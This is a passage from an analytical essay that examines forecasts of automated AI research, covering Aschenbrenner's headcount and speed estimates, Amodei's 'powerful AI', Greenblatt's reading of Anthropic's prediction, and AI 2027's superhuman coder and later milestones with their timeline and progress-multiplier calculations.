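But he also underestimated how many tokens a researcher needs. If an hour of human work takes between 100,000 and a million tokens, as in METR's tasks, half a trillion tokens an hour can replace only 500,000 to 5 million people. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it applied only to tasks that AI could already do. Even 500,000 is more than a thousand times the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner counted at a leading laboratory, so his claim about an enormous workforce holds even if his estimate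 was 200 times too high.

His estimate of their speed contains a separate mistake. He assumed that each automated researcher would start at about five times human speed, then applied a formula from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, by which a laboratory can exchange k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, the laboratory gives up 125 copies for one that runs 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed.

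Aschenbrenner concluded that the laboratory could run a million researchers at about 100 times human speed. They would do as much work as 100 million people, so trading copies for speed would have lost no work, whereas the formula implies a fivefold loss. At five times human speed, 100 million researcher-equivalents are 20 million copies. Dividing by 125 leaves 160,000 copies.

He expected the number of researchers to rise soon to 100 million, working at 100 times human speed, so that each would do a year's work in under four days. This requires models to become about 100 times cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, the cost would fall 100-fold in less than two years even without automated researchers, although a laboratory might spend the savings on larger models instead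 of more copies.

### A decade of progress in a year

If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, they become 100,000 times as efficient in a decade. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could achieve this in a year. He called this tenfold speedup conservative, because research effort would have grown a million-fold.

If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of research effort, an exponent of only 1/6 is enough for a millionfold increase in effort to make progress 10 times as fast. With the same exponent, replacing 300 people with 500,000 to 5 million AI researchers would make progress 3.4 to 5 times as fast, so the decade of progress would still take only two to three years. But nobody has measured this exponent for such a large increase, and if labour can't substitute for experiments, no fixed exponent applies.

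### Too few experiments

Aschenbrenner agreed that compute for experiments was the most important bottleneck. He estimated that a laboratory's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year, which is one for every thousand researchers if there are 100 million of them. He therefore claimed only that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of each unit of compute, not that research would go a million times faster.

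His first suggestion was that they could test ideas at a small scale and extrapolate. The original Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. This works for ideas whose benefits carry over to large models, but it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu's less favourable estimate, which applies when experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models.

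He also argued that each tenfold gain in training efficiency would allow ten times as many experiments. That could explain how progress continues after it has sped up, but not the initial tenfold speedup. The argument also fails if a laboratory uses the same gains to build larger models and needs larger experiments to match.

Aschenbrenner's argument about wasted compute is stronger. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less compute if they avoided bugs and ran only informative experiments. Automated researchers could spend the equivalent of months checking code before a run, and they might predict more results without running experiments. An intern at a leading laboratory told Aschenbrenner that a senior researcher kept rejecting proposed experiments because the results were already obvious to him. If fewer bugs and better predictions each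 cut compute use by a factor of three, together they would cut it by a factor of nine. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a tenfold gain is therefore credible, although the evidence is informal and the reduction from better predictions depends on research taste.

James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, made a good counterargument based on academic research. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet about a thousand people inside the AI companies produce most of the important algorithmic progress. Bradbury argued that this was because academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that far fewer academics were good enough to count, that most had worked on the wrong problems, and that they didn't know what the companies knew. These differences make academia a poor comparison, but they don't show that labour can replace compute. The only evidence he offered for that was a rumour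 that Google DeepMind had much more experiment compute than OpenAI without progressing much faster.

A new main model also takes months to train. Aschenbrenner suggested doing only a few large runs during the year, or giving up one of the five factors of ten in efficiency to train faster, which would cut a three-month run to about nine days. The laboratory would still need time to test each model.

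### Diminishing returns and the last tenth of the job

Aschenbrenner compared algorithmic progress with growth in research staff to judge whether the loop would sustain itself. Algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If algorithms that are 100 times as efficient can run 100 times as many AI researchers, and the next gain of that size needs only ten times as many, progress accelerates.

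But by Aschenbrenner's own trend, compute had also grown about 100-fold in those four years, and some of the progress was surely due to that growth. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without it. The later analysis by Forethought reached the same conclusion as Aschenbrenner, but it also measured research effort by the number of human researchers, so its estimate has the same problem. Aschenbrenner's second argument, which avoids this problem, was that even if the loop eventually faded, such a huge one-time increase in researchers could bring years of progress first.

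He conceded that the last tenth of the job might be particularly hard to automate, and sketched a slower path:

- 2026–27: AI can almost replace an engineer but has blind spots elsewhere, and work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
- 2027–28: AI does over 90% of the research, and progress is more than 3 times as fast.
- 2028–29: automation is complete, and progress is more than 10 times as fast.

METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast in 2026. The estimate fits the first stage of this path well, to the extent that benchmark scores reflect the speed of the work.

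### Amodei's country of geniuses

Four months after Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set a higher bar. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disliked the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI" instead, by which he meant a model with these properties:

- Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing.
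- Access: it can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- Independence: it carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
- Scale: the computing power that trained it can run millions of copies at about 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition specifies the human comparison, the speed and the number of copies, which most earlier milestones left vague. It doesn't mention AI research, because he was interested in what such a system would do for medicine, the economy and government over the following five to ten years. He rejected the idea that it would transform the world within days, because cells can only grow so fast, data can be scarce, and clinical trials take time. But he guessed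 that the most important discoveries in biology could still come at least ten times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt worked out what powerful AI would have to automate in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025). He inferred three abilities from Amodei's description:

- AI research: it can advance AI with practically no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
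- Other sciences: in most relevant fields, it can do practically all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory.
- Office work: it can do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies for perhaps a quarter or more of that work in America.

The first ability is Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. Greenblatt considered it the minimum and the easiest to check, at least for people inside an AI company.

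### Anthropic's prediction

Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In recommendations sent to the White House science office in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It was more confident in its blog post about the recommendations, writing that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this to Amodei's essay, which makes no such prediction. Greenblatt noticed the difference and assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

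He then worked out what would have to happen for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By June 2026, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive. By September, it would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person many months. It would fully automate research engineering in December and the rest of AI research in February 2027. Greenblatt expected much less by the end of 2026, with engineers about 1.75 times as productive and AI usually able to do tasks that take a person nearly a day.

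In late 2026 the deadline had not yet passed, but AI progress was far behind this schedule. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents still failed most research tasks of two to four hours, and people still controlled research at Anthropic. OpenAI's tasks differ from the engineering tasks Greenblatt had in mind, but the gap between hours and months is too large to be explained by that difference. On this measure, AI was somewhat behind even Greenblatt's forecast.

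However, Greenblatt may have been too cautious about the effect on progress. He estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only 70%. If METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is right, AI had already sped up progress by about 45% if it caused just over half of that acceleration, and by 90% if it caused all of it. Either AI was helping with much more than engineering, or the acceleration was smaller than benchmark scores suggest.

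Greenblatt proposed counting the prediction as false if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the probability of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. That date is nearly two years later than the blog post's date for powerful AI, and Clark's forecast covers only the minimum that powerful AI would have to do.

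### A product and an internal tool

The remote worker is a product that its developer has to make useful to thousands of different companies, and its effect depends on how many of them want it. The automated researcher is an internal tool that only has to work with its developer's own code and methods, and the developer could start using it the day it was ready without telling anyone. OpenAI has since set a goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028.

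A drop-in remote worker and an automated AI researcher could each be developed without the other. A remote worker with the ability of an average employee could take over millions of jobs in accounting and customer service and contribute little to AI research. A superb automated researcher might know too little about accounting to replace a bookkeeper. Aschenbrenner obscured this difference by expecting drop-in workers as intelligent as the smartest people, since such workers could do either job.

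Both milestones are defined in terms of jobs, which makes them easy to picture but hard to test. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a writer at Epoch AI who wanted to find out how close AI was to replacing him started by picking out individual tasks from his work. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them, which is the problem Davidson had with his fixed list of tasks. AI could do most of the remote jobs of 2024 without ever qualifying as a drop-in replacement for the remote workers of its own time. The AI Futures Project's later remote-job test for top-expert-dominating AI has a version of this problem.

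Aschenbrenner also assumed that the work of a model's copies adds up. But copies of one model might propose the same experiment and overlook the same mistake, whereas a hundred million people would have different ideas. He argued that copies also have advantages, since a laboratory has to train only one of them and they can share everything they learn. This helps them coordinate but doesn't give them different ideas. Whitfill and Wu's λ discounts parallel work for this kind of reason, while Aschenbrenner's headcount includes no such discount.

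Aschenbrenner said little about how good the copies' judgment would be. He started with AI that can do a researcher's job, then imagined 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an exceptionally productive OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll suggests that a staff of such people would progress several times as fast as a staff of median researchers, so his example assumes an advantage that his definition of the automated researcher doesn't require.

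The headcount also depends on AI needing almost no supervision. If 300 human researchers had to oversee 100 million AI researchers, each would be responsible for over 300,000. Aschenbrenner expected an earlier period in which AI still needed some supervision, but he didn't estimate how many AI researchers one person could usefully direct during it.

Aschenbrenner also did not specify how much of AI research is engineering. If making engineers ten times more productive speeds up progress 1.7 times, as Greenblatt estimated, then engineering makes up about 46% of the work under Amdahl's law. Even if engineering took no time, progress would then be less than twice as fast, unless the laboratory also changed how it worked. Millions of excellent AI engineers would therefore not be enough for Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup, which also depends on AI that is good at choosing experiments.

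## The superhuman coder of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, divides the job of Aschenbrenner's automated researcher in two and sets a milestone for the engineering half alone. A fictional company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. By the end of that year, the company has AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

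Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define a superhuman coder (SC) as an AI system that meets these conditions:

- Number: the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
- Cost: running them would take 5% of the company's compute budget.
- Work: the agents do the coding tasks in AI research, such as implementing experiments. They don't have to think up experiments or decide which ones to run.
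- Speed: on average, each agent does these tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- Breadth: the agents can do such tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

A company with 400 research engineers would need 12,000 agents (400 × 30). Each agent completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, so together they would complete as many tasks as 360,000 such engineers would (12,000 × 30). A job that takes the best engineer six weeks would take one agent one working day.

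The definition requires even more than the figure of 360,000 suggests. Some steps in a project have to follow others, so one engineer who works 30 times faster is more useful than 30 engineers working at normal speed. In a correction added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic treat a 30-fold gain in speed as worth 900 times as many workers. By that measure, the 12,000 agents are worth 10.8 million engineers.

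Speed here means how quickly the AI finishes a task, not how quickly it writes. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude the time an experiment spends running. They also allow one agent to consist of several copies of a model, such as copies attempting the same task in parallel.

They chose 5% because they projected that AI companies would be using about that share of their compute for automated research by then. This condition makes the milestone depend on a company's chips as well as its AI. For a later milestone with the same speed and number conditions, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips could run 50,000 agents, or one agent for every ten chips. The company with 400 engineers would then need 120,000 chips for its agents and 2.4 million in total. With the same AI but only a million chips in total, it could run only 5,000 agents, so it would miss the milestone.

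The definition also varies slightly between documents. Kokotajlo and Lifland count all human researchers, not only research engineers. If the company also employs 200 scientists, it needs 18,000 agents instead of 12,000. They fix the headcount at what they would have projected in 2025, so that a company can't get closer to the milestone by dismissing staff. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes the SC as equal in value to the company's human coders if there were 30 copies of each and all worked 30 times faster. This test is easier because it compares the agents with the whole coding staff rather than with the best engineer.

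None of these versions specifies how to take the average. Suppose an agent does nine out of ten equally long tasks 100 times as fast as the best engineer, and the tenth at the same speed. The average of the ten speed ratios is about 90, which meets the condition, but the agent finishes the whole set only about 9 times as fast, which falls short of it. Measuring the time for the whole set suits the milestone better, since a laboratory has to finish the slow tasks too.

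### Coding before choosing experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland put coding first because it has plentiful data and checkable results. Automatic checks also let a company generate more training data. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that coding was a practical place to start too, because the forecasters wanted to know when AI would automate AI research and METR's time horizons gave them a trend in coding ability to extend.

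Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that many of an SC's tasks, like research, are hard to check, such as writing secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended. They think the method that trains an AI to do these tasks might, with some adjustments, also train it to do research. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy can be hard for machines and vice versa, as a reason to distrust anyone's guess about which skill AI will acquire last. They therefore give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a superhuman AI researcher, the next milestone in their sequence.

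This is also why AI 2027 expected the first SC to have some research taste, although the definition doesn't require it. A great engineer and a great scientist might have the same general skills, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. An AI that had learned these skills on long coding projects could also use them to choose experiments.

How much research taste the SC would have is much less clear. Lifland and Jurkovic expect at least the 50th percentile of researchers at the leading companies. A footnote in the same document gives an estimate of roughly the 80th percentile, with a 20% chance that the first SC matches or beats the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the 25th. The argument about shared skills makes some taste likely but doesn't show which estimate is right. The difference matters because, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's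 poll of eight researchers and engineers, the median answer was that taste alone would make a company staffed by its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers.

### Five times faster software progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a superhuman coder would give a company a "progress multiplier" of 5, meaning its software would improve as much in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI developed after 2024. The multiplier doesn't apply to progress from additional computing power. If software and compute each contribute half of normal progress, and software improves five times as fast, AI as a whole improves three times as fast.

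The forecast starts from coding that is about 100 times faster. The definition supplies a factor of 30, and the rest is a round guess for the larger number of agents and for replacing average engineers with the equal of the best. Since Amdahl's law alone would turn this into a fivefold speedup only if coding filled 81% of the work, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely mainly on changes in how the laboratory works. They estimate these factors:

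| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Factor |
|---|---|
| Focus: all the experiment compute can go to the most valuable project for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments: teams look for ways to learn the same thing with less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste: agents find bugs before a run and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Richer experiments: each run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
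| Lack of diversity: copies of one model share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these give 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 5.

The chips in their typical laboratory are rarely idle even now, so faster coding can't do much to increase the compute used for experiments. The fivefold speedup has to come from learning about five times as much from the same compute.

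Focus is the largest of these effects, and its size depends on how much the projects differ in value. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that a team whose share of the compute rises from 20% to 100% now goes only about 1.5 times as fast, since it still has to stop and write code. With an SC, it might go 5 times as fast, but the other four teams would have to wait. If all five projects were equally valuable, the laboratory would gain nothing. If the best one accounted for 40% of progress, running it 5 times as fast would double the total. A factor of 1.5 to 3 thus assumes that the best project is 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as the average one, and that the laboratory knows which one it is. This is plausible in a field where a few ideas matter a lot, but recognizing the best project takes research taste, which the definition of the SC doesn't include.

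The estimate for waste looks cautious next to the 3- to 10-fold saving that people at AI laboratories suggested to Aschenbrenner. The estimate for smaller experiments is harder to defend, because it fails when an idea works in small models but not in large ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that some research loses most of its value when the experiments are smaller. They expect companies to shift towards work that needs less compute, such as complicated software that helps a model use its abilities.

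Multiplying the factors is also risky, because they overlap. When an agent stops a run early, for example, it already saves much of the compute that a smaller experiment would save. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a 2024 survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5, but multiplying their estimates for separate effects gave about 14. The same discount would reduce 5.8 to about 2. But the 5.8 leaves out both any help the SC gives with choosing experiments and its ability to build better training environments for the next model.

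Other estimates vary just as widely. In the timelines forecast, Jurkovic put the SC's multiplier at 5.5 (80% interval 2 to 20) and Lifland put it at 8.5 (2.5 to 40). Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview that a later version of the model gives a speedup of about 15 for unlimited coding labour. Greenblatt estimates a far smaller gain, 70%, from engineers ten times as productive. Multipliers of 5 and 2 are both within the reasonable range, but a multiplier of 2 would make the SC a much less dramatic event.

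Kokotajlo and Lifland give a separate reply to people who cite Amdahl's law. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. Even if researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments, progress can more than double, because each experiment teaches them more. This is a good reply to the claim that the law always caps the speed of research, but it doesn't support the case for the SC, which helps carry out experiments rather than choose them.

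### Ten years or six weeks

To forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide what score on an existing test would indicate one. They used METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland set the requirement at 10 years of working time (20,000 hours), about 83 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half (240 hours).

Lifland first thought that an AI would probably qualify if it could fairly reliably do real coding projects that take the best people six months. He then raised the six-month figure because METR's tasks are easier than real work in some ways, such as the feedback they provide, and because the people METR timed were neither the very best nor familiar with the code. Lifland and Jurkovic mention that such people took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code. Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement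 runs from one month to 1,200 years.

Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed would score only about 90 minutes on the same scale, so an AI might outdo people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues. This is a good argument for a low requirement, but for a milestone weaker than the SC, which has to match the best engineer across all the coding in AI research. Lifland's number fits that definition better, although its interval is too wide to narrow the answer much.

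Their disagreement affects the date less if the time horizon's growth speeds up. The forecast assumes that the horizon was doubling every four and a half months in March 2025. If that pace continues, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's requirement after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. But Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" path on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that path, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's requirement after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, and becomes infinite after 45.

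titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to exactly this property. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, noted that the curve becomes infinite on the same date whatever the requirement and whatever the starting point. A Reddit user had lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued for such a path mainly on the grounds that a two-month project requires few skills that a one-month project doesn't, whereas a two-day task requires noticeably more than a one-day task. In the AXRP interview, Lifland added that an AI better than people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon must eventually become infinite. This argument doesn't determine when that would happen, and Lifland agreed that estimates of the timing rest largely on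 intuition.

To show how little the data settle, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with METR's data and read off when each would meet the two requirements:

| Growth of the time horizon | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential path, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the faster pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
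| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

Titotal endorsed none of these paths. The two fastest now look wrong, because OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. On the two steady paths, the date shifts by two to four years depending on which requirement is chosen.

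METR's tests could not have confirmed either requirement. The lower requirement is 15 times the longest horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026, and that limit was for a 50% success rate rather than the required 80%. Lifland concedes in the AXRP interview that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to count as a superhuman coder.

### Two forecasts and their corrections

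The calculation from time horizons is the simpler of two methods in the timelines forecast. It also adds four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about a month because companies have better models than they release, and speeds everything up as AI begins to help with research. Lifland put more weight on the second method, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters first estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then how long it will take to get from there to an SC. Lifland and Jurkovic divide the remaining distance into seven gaps, which together give a more concrete picture of an SC than the time horizon does. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the pace of 2024, from Lifland and from two professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch:

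| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 2 |
| The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The SC's speed and low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

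These add up to three and a half years for Lifland and more than six for FutureSearch, before counting any help from AI. They disagree most about work from a vague description. FutureSearch's forecasters argued that an AI without tests to pass would have to deal with the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people.

The first method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The second gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, their overall medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. The scenario's date was earlier than all three, although the forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

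Several corrections moved the forecast dates later, and two concern the progress multiplier. The original model left out diminishing returns, so if AI made a laboratory twice as fast, software improved twice as fast. Correcting this in May 2025 added 13 months to Lifland's median under the first method and 8 under the second. With some smaller changes, his medians became February 2029 and March 2030. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a programming error that overstated how much AI speeds up progress before the SC. In their example, the multiplier halfway to the SC should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

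Titotal also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had typed in and never used the second method's curve for progress on RE-Bench. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those dates, but they differ a lot from it. In a reply to the critique, he and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and said that an SC by 2027 was still a serious possibility. They also paid titotal $500. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how closely a model must match past data. Titotal's critique shows that the forecast dates depend mostly on judgment, but it doesn't undermine the definition of the SC.

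### Where coding ends and research begins

The SC makes sense as a separate milestone only if coding can be separated from the rest of research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the speedup doesn't fully separate the two. They count interpreting results as part of choosing experiments, which the SC doesn't have to do. Yet they expect the SC to save compute by stopping an experiment as soon as it has clearly worked or failed, which requires interpreting the result. Turning a vague description into a finished experiment also requires many small choices about what to measure and what to compare it with. In the notes on his estimates, Lifland acknowledges that he may be underestimating work that is hard to describe as "tasks".

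The definition also leaves out supervision. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to manage large teams of agents. If 100 scientists directed the 12,000 agents in the earlier example, each would be responsible for 120 agents that did as much coding as 3,600 top engineers. If each agent had only one question for every 20 days' worth of an engineer's work, then at 30 times human speed it would ask 1.5 questions a day, and each scientist would have to answer 180 a day. An SC that needed even this little guidance would meet the definition but might spend much of its time waiting for answers.

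The 2025 definition also doesn't specify whether the best engineer may use AI. An engineer who already gets most code from an AI is much harder to outpace by a factor of 30 than one who types it. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that the people in the comparison work without AI, which settles the meaning but makes the test hard to carry out. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, said that METR could no longer really measure how much AI speeds people up, because nobody wanted to give up using it.

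## The superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher

A superhuman coder (SC) leaves the choice of experiments to people. In their takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland define three further milestones between the SC and the end of the takeoff:

- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers. It also has to match other top researchers with different specialities.
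- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): AI that is as fast and numerous as an SAR, but exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the company's median researcher.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI that exceeds the best professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as the best exceeds the median professional in the whole field.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) adds research taste to the coding ability of the superhuman coder (SC). The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) does the same kinds of work as the SAR at the same speed, but does them better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this superiority to every other field.

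"Twice as much" refers to ratios, so if the best researcher's work is worth 3 times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work must be worth 9 (3²) times the best researcher's, before counting its speed. This measures the value of the work itself and ignores any wait for computing power.

### What a superhuman coder might still lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long people would need to turn an SC into an SAR if they had no help from the SC and no additional computing power. Their answer depends on what is missing:

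| What the SC lacks | Probability | Years of human work (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Practice at research, which costs no more compute than training the SC did | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Practice at research, which costs much more compute | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |
| Something that requires new science | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |

The 15% reflects the possible overlap between the skills of great engineers and great scientists.

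If an AI lacks practice at research, people have to build new training environments. It could practise by managing a team of superhuman coders, replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. An AI whose training data end six months ago could try to predict the best breakthroughs since then. Predictions are useful exercises because, unlike most research, they eventually get a clear answer. Practice might also involve large teams of agents on projects that would take people years. A company might then be unable to afford the training until its researchers found more efficient algorithms.

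New science might be necessary if research requires learning from very few examples and present methods can't produce that ability however much the AI practises. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect developing that science to take years but not decades, because game-playing AI overcame similar barriers in about a decade. The comparison is optimistic, since research usually has no equivalent of a game's clear winner.

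They give a 15% chance of no delay and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. Elsewhere in the same forecast, they put the upper end at 20. They assume that the SC arrives in March 2027, and argue that most obstacles to an SAR at that date would also have delayed the SC. The 4-year median therefore applies to a world in which AI has progressed very fast.

### Nineteen years, then ninety-five

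To estimate the gap between SAR and SIAR, they assume that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the value of an AI's work by the same factor. They estimate that by the time AI matches the median researcher, the world will have done 10 years' worth of research at the pace of 2025. People would need 5 more years to reach an SAR, so the total would grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the gap from the median researcher to SAR, so the total would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 to 33.75. That would take people about 19 years.

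This result depends heavily on the 5-year figure. If people needed 10 years instead, the total would double to 20 and then have to quadruple to 80, which would take another 60 years. The 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

The median professional in the whole field is much weaker than the median researcher at a leading company. The gap between median and best is therefore almost twice as large for the field, so ASI has to lead the best human by almost twice as much as an SIAR does. Kokotajlo and Lifland count this extra lead as slightly less than another jump the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. They add only half a jump for all other cognitive tasks because they expect most research skills to transfer. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland explained that he raised the resulting 1.25 jumps to 1.5 to allow for diminishing returns. With the median figures,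 1.5 jumps take about 80 years. The forecast's median is 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million, though Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high.

On AXRP, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. No company will ever build an SAR and then spend 19 years improving it with human labor alone.

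The assumed returns to research are also high. In the median case, each doubling of total research doubles the value of AI labour about four times. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite lower figures from Davidson, 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. They argue that Davidson measures mainly how much less compute new algorithms need to match old AI. They also want to count how much more compute old algorithms would need to match new AI, which could be a far larger amount. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without equalling the best chess programs. Their argument is a good reason to go above Davidson's figure, but it doesn't show by how much. The AI Futures Project later reported that the model had in effect used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another.

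### Multipliers from 25 to 2,000

A progress multiplier of 250 means that progress is 250 times as fast as people could achieve alone at the same stage, not 250 times as fast as in 2025. By then, researchers will have used up many of the easy ideas. Once AI makes discoveries that people could never have made, the multiplier becomes infinite, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that they don't know how to handle this.

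They estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways:

- Separate effects: extending the list of effects behind the SC's multiplier of 5 gave 417.
- Building up from the present staff: making everyone 30 times faster gives 7. Adding 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by 2.5. A discount for copies that share blind spots brings the total to 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.
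- Direct survey: Kokotajlo and Lifland took the speed-up of about 5 from the 2024 survey of AI company employees, doubled it, since only about half of progress comes from software, and applied the same factor of 2.5 for quality. The result was 24.

They rejected 417 as too high and chose 25. The close agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the factor of 2.5, which comes from a poll of eight friends. Rejecting 417 also weakens the case for the SC's multiplier, which relies mainly on the same method.

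The two higher multipliers are extrapolations. The poll put the gap in research taste between median and best researchers at a factor of 3.25. An SIAR is two such gaps above an SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, which raises the SAR's multiplier of 25 to 250. Another 1.25 jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR would multiply this by 18, but the ASI estimate uses a factor of 8 because returns were expected to fall, which gives 2,000.

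### From human years to calendar time

At a constant multiplier of 5, people and AI together would do 4 years of human work in 0.8 years. But the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way. Suppose it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress. If H is the number of human-only years, and a and b are the multipliers at the start and end, the time needed is

T = (H/a) · (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

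For the first gap, this is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61, or 0.40 years. The formula simplifies Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which draws H at random from their ranges. The table compares the two, along with the median estimates of the professional forecasters at FutureSearch:

| Gap | H | a and b | Formula (years) | Simulation (years) | FutureSearch (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 and 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
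| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 and 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | no estimate |

The last two results match because the simulation keeps the multipliers fixed. T is then proportional to H, so the median H gives the median T. The first result differs because the formula ignores the 15% chance that the SC is already an SAR. Including that chance lowers the median H from 4 to 3.4 years and T to 0.34, which rounds to 0.3.

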